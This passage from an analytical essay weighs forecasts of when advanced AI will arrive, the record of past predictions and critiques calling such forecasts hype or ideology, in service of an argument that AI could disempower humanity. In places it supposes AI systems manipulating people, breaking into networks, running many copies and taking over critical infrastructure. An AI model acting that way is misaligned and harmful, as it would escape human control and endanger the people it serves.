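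Landgrebe and Smith do make claims about what machines can achieve, and one of their chapters argues that machines will not master human language. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject and follow complicated instructions. A machine that only appears to understand people could still manipulate them, so denying that this is real mastery does not show that AI will be safe.

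In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues offer what they describe as a formal proof. It concerns a learning machine that receives examples of situations and how people behaved in them. The machine must produce a program, within a set length, that behaves as a person might at least slightly more often than chance. If the machine were efficient, it could be used to solve a puzzle that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. The puzzle is to determine, for a set of inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One could give the machine the labeled inputs and see whether it finds a program that predicts the labels. So if the puzzle is intractable, no efficient learning machine of this kind can exist.

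Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in this proof. The last step works only if the machine can learn from examples of any kind, including the ones in the puzzle. Examples of human behavior have a great deal of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A machine could therefore learn human behavior well and still be useless at the puzzle. Guerzhoy says van Rooij and colleagues proved only that some functions cannot be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. He adds that if one replaced "AGI" in the proof with the recognition of objects in a standard collection of photographs, the same reasoning would show that task to be intractable, although machines have done it well since 2012.

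Defenders of the proof might reply that people can carry out almost any procedure, so records of their behavior must include examples that no machine can learn from. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited memory and use pen and paper for long procedures. If the records include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. He says that nobody has proved AGI impossible, but he does not claim that it is possible. In his view, a successful proof would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behavior and would have to account for some learning methods suiting some kinds of data especially well.

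His reply, published in 2026 in the same journal as the original proof, is convincing. Evidence from language models supports it, since they predict what people write far better than chance. Even if the proof were sound, Dung could still answer it, because it would concern machines that behave like humans. A system that is superhuman at hacking is a PAI even if it behaves nothing like a human.

Guerzhoy also argues against such claims by pointing to evolution. If human beings are physical systems, a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures with human-level language. If that task were intractable, evolution would have needed almost unbelievable luck. This is a strong reason to think a natural process can do the task, but it doesn't show that people can do it by 2100. Even the largest training run in Dung's projection uses far less computation than Cotra estimates evolution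 used.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions change slowly. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since they had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, they cite a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

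Forecasts often mix up technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates these stages and attributes some of the disagreement about dates to people forecasting different ones. It also describes 2116, the survey's date for the full automation of labor, as a deployment date. But the survey asked only when full automation and HLMI would be feasible, so the gap between their dates is not an estimate of how long adoption takes.

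Some routes to disempowerment require wide adoption of AI, such as those in which people put it in charge of infrastructure, weapons or large parts of the economy. If institutions take until 2070 to hand over that much control, these dangers will not arrive before then.

Other routes need very little adoption. A system that breaks into networks can use computers people already own, and an AI company can run a million copies of a model on its own machines before any hospital has bought one. AI companies also adopt their own models faster than anyone else does. Military adoption has also been quicker than the comparison with electricity would suggest. According to the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's report, autonomous weapons "have arrived in force".

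Narayanan and Kapoor answer at least part of this by distinguishing what a system can do from how much power it has. They expect people to give a system control over important matters only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. Under Dung's strong definition of "capable", this is an objection to premise 1. An AI that had taken over every network would still need power stations, chip factories and repair crews. As long as those depend on human workers, it could do terrible damage but would have trouble doing without people, which makes *permanent* disempowerment harder. The timing may therefore depend more on the spread of capable robots than on the spread of chatbots.

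Slow adoption can also increase the danger. An agency that takes ten years to adopt AI for its ordinary work may take as long to adopt AI that protects its computers, and attackers will use AI sooner than that. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to expect AI to change most jobs gradually, but it is a weaker guide to when a few very capable systems could become dangerous, because that depends on the least protected institutions as well as typical ones.

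### War and economic collapse

Dung concedes that a disaster such as an all-out nuclear war could make premise 1 false, but he leaves readers to judge how likely such a disaster is. Readers with no clear view can treat his argument and its conclusion as conditional on no such disaster happening.

The later AI would otherwise arrive, the more the risk of war should lower confidence in the premise. Suppose the risk of a civilization-ending war is 0.3 percent a year. The chance of at least one such war is then about 4 percent between 2026 and 2040, and about 20 percent between 2026 and 2100. A reader who expects dangerous AI in the 2030s therefore has little reason to lower the premise's probability, while a reader who expects it in the 2090s should lower it by about a fifth.

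Smaller shocks are more likely and would cause delays. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there could cut off the supply for years. The war could also lead governments to spend far more on military AI, which would make up for some of the lost time and might mean that armies get the first very powerful systems. A ten-year interruption would make a forecast of arrival in 2035 wrong but hardly affect the probability that people can build such systems by 2100.

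## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, and the dates that have passed were all too early. But over the past few years, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated what AI would do in the next year or two. Anyone who relies on a forecast arrival date has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

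### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would pass for a person in 30 percent of short typed conversations. The organizers of the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, which gave AI its name, hoped that ten researchers could make significant progress in one summer. Herbert Simon, who attended, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

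Such predictions are famous partly because they were bold, and they may not represent what most researchers thought. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made them, and his results suggest that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* mentions two reasons published dates tend to be early: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

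*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of past AI forecasts, used a database of 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50 percent chance, or the median answer of a group. A survey of many researchers therefore counted as one prediction, the same as a remark by one journalist.

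Predicted dates for AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common even among experts. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular claims about these predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of the 55 predictions by people with a known or estimated life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death. The second, that people always predict AI is about twenty years away, had some support, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Because the two groups' predictions were so similar, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill.

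That comparison was a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains. The public dataset does not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding rests on an error, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown:

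| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ. AGI researchers gave early dates, much as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and people outside the field gave late ones. We can't tell from this breakdown which group is right.

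Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and suspected that newer predictions had the same faults. But until human-level AI arrives, a prediction of its date can be proven too early but not too late. Suppose that in 1970 a hundred researchers had given dates spread evenly between 1980 and 2100, and that human-level AI will arrive in 2040, the midpoint. By 2012, about 27 of them would have been proven too early, although the group as a whole had no bias.

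Armstrong and Sotala's more lasting argument is that experts develop good judgment when they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, and nobody has had that kind of feedback on a date for AGI. They add that people can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of routine work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. A forecast based on computing power is therefore only as good as the argument that AGI needs no new ideas, and they found that forecasters often left that argument out. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by Armstrong and two co-authors on five famous predictions, reports that models did better than expert judgment.

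### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Forecasters can get feedback on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100. For distant dates, the organizers therefore rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would say.

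Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median forecast for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among nine AI experts. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game quickly. A system could do all this without being able to disempower anyone.

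The superforecasters' answers also depended on the question. They gave a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor. The same survey asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year. Their median probability was 3.8 percent by 2070 but 3 percent by 2100, and no one person could consistently believe both.

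Most of the superforecasters' doubt about human extinction concerned what would happen after AGI arrived. Hadshar reports that those who answered the later survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent. When told to assume AGI by 2070, they raised their estimate to 1 percent. AI experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

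| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend.

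The AI results support the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', though it is hard to say how strongly. The experts assigned each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios favors the experts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes that the outcomes were independent. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four, and counting them as a single surprise reduces the ratio to only about 2.5 to 1.

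### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A group more enthusiastic about AI made more accurate forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI later reviewed the results.

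| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
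| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, partly because OpenAI announced while the survey was open that its model o3 had scored 24 percent. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Outdated information made the Cybench forecast less accurate, because the organizers gave 35 percent as the best score without knowing that a government institute had already measured 45 percent.

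Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than respondents expected. They thought models would come close to the highest achievable score within the year, but the models fell about seven points short. Epoch AI found the respondents' reasons for optimism broadly sound and could not fully explain the miss.

Respondents overestimated coding scores but underestimated revenue, which was the largest surprise. Many assumed the companies' revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

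In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and reached a stronger conclusion. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. They reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

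"Almost everyone" is a slight exaggeration, because respondents to the earlier survey correctly predicted performance on FrontierMath for 2025. Todd also thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

The most dramatic error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he thought original discoveries might be much harder for AI than difficult problems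 with known answers.

### Predictions by company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have mostly erred in the other direction. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions and marked only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures include predictions by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete.

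| Source | Date made | Prediction or target | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Falling due |
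| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Movement toward AGI over "the next five to 10 years" | Not due until 2030–2035 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI described one that month |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 | Not yet due |

Todd judges the leaders more kindly, saying that anyone who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Amodei's prediction about code fits this range if he meant code at his own company, where AI's share passed 80 percent about fourteen months later. The prediction was much harder to meet in the rest of the software industry. Altman's prediction is difficult to refute because he said "may", and what counts as joining the workforce is also debatable.

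OpenAI's targets are goals as well as forecasts, and the company itself judges whether it has met them. Its AI research intern appeared on schedule, but in November its agents still needed help to finish most research tasks of a few hours.

Anthropic's forecast is more ambitious. It describes systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and, as quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, reason through complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks". The mathematical results of 2026 come close to that standard in one discipline. Models are still much weaker at choosing research questions and judging results, so the forecast will probably fail unless they improve a great deal in the next few months.

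AI Forecast Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than most. The annual State of AI Report grades every prediction it publishes. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These totals don't show whether its editors tend to be too optimistic, because a wrong prediction can be either too early or too late.

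### The Metaculus date

In October 2022, the date forecast on Metaculus was 2040. By January 2024, when Bales and colleagues cited it, the date had moved about eight years earlier, to 2032, based on more than 2,500 predictions. In a 2026 snapshot it was August 2032, so it had hardly changed since then, even as AI made rapid progress.

Metaculus has a separate question about a weaker form of AGI, and the predicted date for it has been less stable. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported an expected date of January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier. At least one of those dates must be wrong by eight years or more. Users can revise their predictions at any time, so the site is a good record of current opinion, but its accuracy on AGI will remain unknown until somebody builds such a system.

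### Does accuracy about benchmarks carry over to AGI?

So far, checking who was right about the past few years has not shown whom to trust about AGI. In the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

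People who predict similar benchmark scores can still disagree about when AGI will arrive because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. Erdil doubts that high scores mean AGI is close, so a high score does not surprise him much. If Lifland had given some score a 30 percent probability and Erdil 25 percent, reaching that score would favor Lifland's view by only 1.2 to 1.

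This also helps to explain how forecasters could be too optimistic about AGI for seventy years and too pessimistic about benchmarks more recently. They may have underestimated how soon machines would pass particular tests and overestimated what else those machines could do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, similarly thinks that current models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures count against his claim about usefulness, since customers have paid more than either group expected.

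Few forecasts that looked even five years ahead can be checked yet. One that can is an essay about 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in August 2021 and later evaluated for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, and AI experts gave 9 percent. Dung's deadline is seventy years after 2030.

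### What repeated errors justify

Someone who has underestimated benchmark scores several times should expect higher scores next time. Applying a similar correction to forecasts of AGI gives very different dates depending on which past error one uses. Models came close to Todd's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath in about a quarter of the time he had allowed. Shortening the wait for AGI by the same proportion would move the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel to the early 2030s. Using the apparent error about Millennium Prize problems would move it to 2028, and using the error about SWE-bench Verified would make it later than 2050.

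Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says his early forecasts were too low because he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 he had stopped doing this, and his forecasts improved. Raising his newer forecasts to make up for the old error would therefore correct for it twice.

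80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have moved their AGI dates earlier in recent years. This doesn't imply that the dates will keep moving earlier, because a forecaster who expects to have an earlier date next year should adopt it now. A forecaster who has done so should be as ready to move the date later as earlier. The *AI 2027* group moved its dates later in December 2025, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them earlier again in November 2026 because AI seemed to be speeding up research at Anthropic.

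Repeated errors justify less confidence in forecasts, especially in very low probabilities. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and it happened. They gave AGI by 2030 a 1 percent chance at the same time, and because the subjects are related, that forecast deserves less trust than their record in geopolitics would suggest. Raising it to 5 or 10 percent would be reasonable, but going above 50 percent would require evidence about AGI itself, because the errors show only that the superforecasters were overconfident.

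## Is the expectation of near-term advanced AI a product of hype or ideology?

Some critics focus less on the evidence that advanced AI will arrive soon than on the people who believe it will. They object that the belief enriches those who spread it, that it comes from a futurist ideology, that it helps bring about what it predicts, or that it distracts people from the harm AI does now. Writers often combine these objections. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* held that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race, attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation and lets a few technology executives dominate the debate. Someone could accept all of these claims and still expect dangerous AI within twenty years.

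### When does the origin of a belief matter?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, and chemists believe this because of later experiments.

How a belief arose can still be a good reason to trust it less. Suppose someone reads 20 degrees on a thermometer and then learns that its needle has been stuck there for years. The room may well be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no longer a reason to think so. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It works if the person would have formed the belief whether or not it was true, and has no other evidence for it. A working thermometer that also read 20 degrees would defeat the argument. Even a successful debunking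 argument only removes support for a belief and provides no evidence against it.

### Do the forecasters profit from their forecasts?

The complaint about money is an argument of this kind:

1. Many people who predict that advanced AI will arrive soon gain if others believe them.
2. People tend to promote beliefs that they gain from, whether or not those beliefs are true.
3. Their predictions are therefore weak evidence that advanced AI will arrive soon.

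AI companies clearly gain from the expectation of near-term advanced AI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. *The AGI Mythology* also describes today's language models as brilliant marketing, because companies present them as proof that larger advances are close. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "artificial intelligence" itself as a marketing term. They argue that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction both exaggerate what the technology can do.

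Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how much money can depend on such expectations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A company in that position needs investors who believe AI will soon become much more powerful.

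The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in *Why the AI Hype Is Another Tech Bubble* (2024) that enthusiasm for AI resembles five earlier bubbles, including the dot-com boom. That is a useful warning for investors, but shares can be overpriced even when the technology works, as with the internet, which kept spreading after dot-com shares crashed.

How far a reader should discount a prediction depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI is near. If a chief executive had a 90 percent chance of predicting near-term AGI when it was near and an 80 percent chance when it was not, hearing the prediction should raise the reader's probability only to about 53 percent. If an independent expert's chances of making the same prediction were 70 and 20 percent, hearing it should raise the reader's probability to about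 78 percent. A prediction from an executive who would make it whether or not AGI was near should not lower the reader's probability but leave it at 50 percent.

This discount applies to testimony, not to results that other people can check. A proof accepted by the Lean proof checker is correct no matter who paid for it. Companies choose which results to publish, so their own tests deserve less trust than outside ones. But they have published unflattering results. Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, and OpenAI reported how often its agents fail at research tasks.

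Dung relies on test results and a projection of computing power, so the complaint about money hardly affects his evidence. It applies more to Bales and colleagues, whose expectation of near-term advanced AI depends partly on the stated aims of AI companies. Even with good measurements, a forecaster has to judge how present abilities will develop, and interests can influence that judgment.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters with no evident stake in AI companies gave AGI the same probability of arriving this century as the experts did, and a slightly earlier median date. Company publicity may have influenced them through the news, but a wish to sell AI does not explain their answers. Their dates are well after those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits the suspicion that the people with the most to gain give the earliest dates. That suspicion is a reason not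 to take the companies' word that AGI will arrive within a few years, but it has little bearing on whether AGI will arrive by 2100.

### Warnings from the companies themselves

AI companies publicize the dangers of their technology as well as its progress, which seems unlikely to attract buyers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks of all kinds.

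The warning may be sincere, but American companies also have a legal reason to list every serious risk, since investors can sue over one they leave out. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and thinks the company plays down the danger to sound normal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic did not expect talk of extinction to help sell its shares, which counts against the idea that such talk is advertising.

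Anthropic has also refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by saying he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. The episode suggests that Anthropic does not simply maximize revenue, but it is much weaker evidence about the company's forecasts, because the dispute was about how the government may use AI, not when more powerful systems will arrive.

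The company's legal structure is also limited evidence. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust that will elect most of the board and whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. A single share held for the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters and no right to profits. This structure protects the company's leaders from pressure by ordinary shareholders, but founders and employees still stand to gain from their other shares.

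On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and improve safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If these leaders talked about powerful AI only to sell it, they would have little reason to ask for a delay.

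A joint slowdown could still be profitable, because no company would fall behind and all of them could spend less on the race. The investor Marc Andreessen made a related accusation in 2023, that some pessimists are executives who want regulation to protect a "cartel" of existing companies from new competitors (quoted in Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Supporting a slowdown also commits a company to little until there is an agreement, and Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

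On September 18, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies, arguing that rivals may not legally agree to slow their progress and that slowing makes subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A complaint is only an allegation, and even if this one succeeded, it would not show that the leaders' fears are insincere. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has similar fears, saying AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if private agreements between companies govern its safety.

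Skeptics have interests too. Nick Clegg, as president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserve full attention and doubted many of the more futuristic predictions. Meta develops AI and would have to obey any new rules about it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically played down the risks of their products. Andreessen invests in AI companies, researchers who study present harms compete with safety researchers for attention and funding, and critics of hype have books to sell. Anyone who discounts forecasts because of the forecaster's interests should discount these doubts in the same way.

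### Does the expectation come from a futurist ideology?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion transcribed in Truthdig, Torres describes transhumanism as the backbone of the group. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings radically, an idea Torres says eugenicists developed in the twentieth century. Torres argues that people who expect AGI to bring paradise and people who expect it to kill everyone both belong to this tradition and differ mainly over how likely the disaster is.

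*The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, summarizes her paper with Émile Torres. They argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people pursuing it. Their argument is about why people want AGI and whom it may harm, so it could all be true even if AGI arrived in 2030.

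The history of these ideologies counts against the arrival premise only if they are the main reason people expect AGI soon, and if they would lead people to expect it whatever the evidence was.

The claim about evidence fits some early futurists. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration, and in 1909 predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that nobody could yet predict what process would bring about the singularity, and that this didn't matter. Someone who thinks the process doesn't matter won't change their mind because of evidence that a particular method has failed.

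It is harder to show that these ideologies explain the expectation in general. Torres dates the modern movements from the late 1980s, decades after Alan Turing and Herbert Simon made their predictions. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that effective altruists often worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that opposing camps in Silicon Valley share, such as that human minds are not special and that the future will soon become very strange, but says Torres too often treats everyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs as holding them all.

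Fisher and Severini suspect that surveys of experts hide the influence of earlier futurists. Bostrom rejected their arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys instead, but many respondents had probably absorbed the futurists' ideas. This is a fair criticism of the survey he conducted with Müller, which drew heavily on people at specialist conferences. It applies less to the broader 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, although those respondents too may have picked up predicted dates from colleagues and the press.

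Open Philanthropy, which Brennan describes as a large effective altruist funder, asked for Cotra's forecast, so one of the most influential estimates did come from within these movements. That is a reason to examine it closely, but the main error found in later checks had made her date too late. Ideological pressure for early dates would be more likely to make it too early. Checking her figures does not test the assumption that enough computing power will produce transformative AI, which critics and supporters may share.

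### Could the prediction make itself true?

Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in near-term AGI reinforces itself. Companies and governments that expect AGI want to build it before their rivals do, so they spend more and take more risks, which brings it closer. They write that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Recent statements from the industry support this account. Huamani reports that in July 2026 senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Anthropic's belief that it must automate AI research or lose to its rivals reflects the same pressure.

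However, this argument undermines itself as an objection to the arrival premise. If belief in AGI speeds up research, then powerful people's belief in it makes its near-term arrival more likely. Similarly, a baseless rumor that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money until the bank does fail. Anyone who sees the line outside should then expect a failure, however the rumor began.

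Belief has this effect only if a lack of effort is holding AGI back. Suppose AGI needs 100 units of research and a race raises the yearly output from 2 units to 5. The wait then falls from 50 years to 20. But if there is a 30 percent chance that no amount of effort could produce AGI this century, even unlimited effort can't raise the probability of arrival by 2100 above 70 percent. Dung's premise 1 already assumes that people put in enough effort, so a race mainly supports his premise 2, that someone will build the AI.

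The argument also shows a weakness in Russell's comparison with an asteroid, which would arrive on the same day whatever people believed about it. Fisher and Severini hope that more doubt about AGI will give governments and companies room to choose a different future. Belief that AGI is near can also delay it, as September's calls for a slowdown show, so the overall effect of belief on when it arrives is uncertain.

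They also object that the belief depends on contestable views about history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics. They say transformationalists have to defend three claims: that non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognize it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They argue that science cannot settle these claims and that historians and philosophers should therefore join engineers in the debate.

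The criticism fits the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who traces accelerating progress back to the Big Bang. Dung's argument relies on weaker assumptions. A machine could disempower people even if they did not consider it intelligent, and his projection assumes that computing power will grow much more slowly than it has recently. His argument also doesn't require growth to continue forever. Many technologies improve quickly and then level off in an S-shaped curve, but AI could level off above human ability.

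Skeptics' theories of history have also led to wrong predictions. Fisher and Severini describe how the forecaster Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's longtime opponent, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and predicted that it would level off at about 72 percent. In the United States it has since reached about 92 percent. The curve had the right shape, but Modis could not tell from the early data where it would flatten. Forecasters who expect AI to level off have the same difficulty.

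### Does talk of future AI distract from present harms?

Gebru, *Nature*'s editors and several other critics say that fear of future AI draws attention away from biased systems, misinformation and the loss of privacy. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow current problems, and argues that such fears help a few companies justify their control of the technology.

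Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from popular writing. Its main premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype and investment increase.
- Technology executives dominate debates about policy while asking to regulate themselves.
- Companies direct public discussion toward future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their proposals on AI that does not yet exist.

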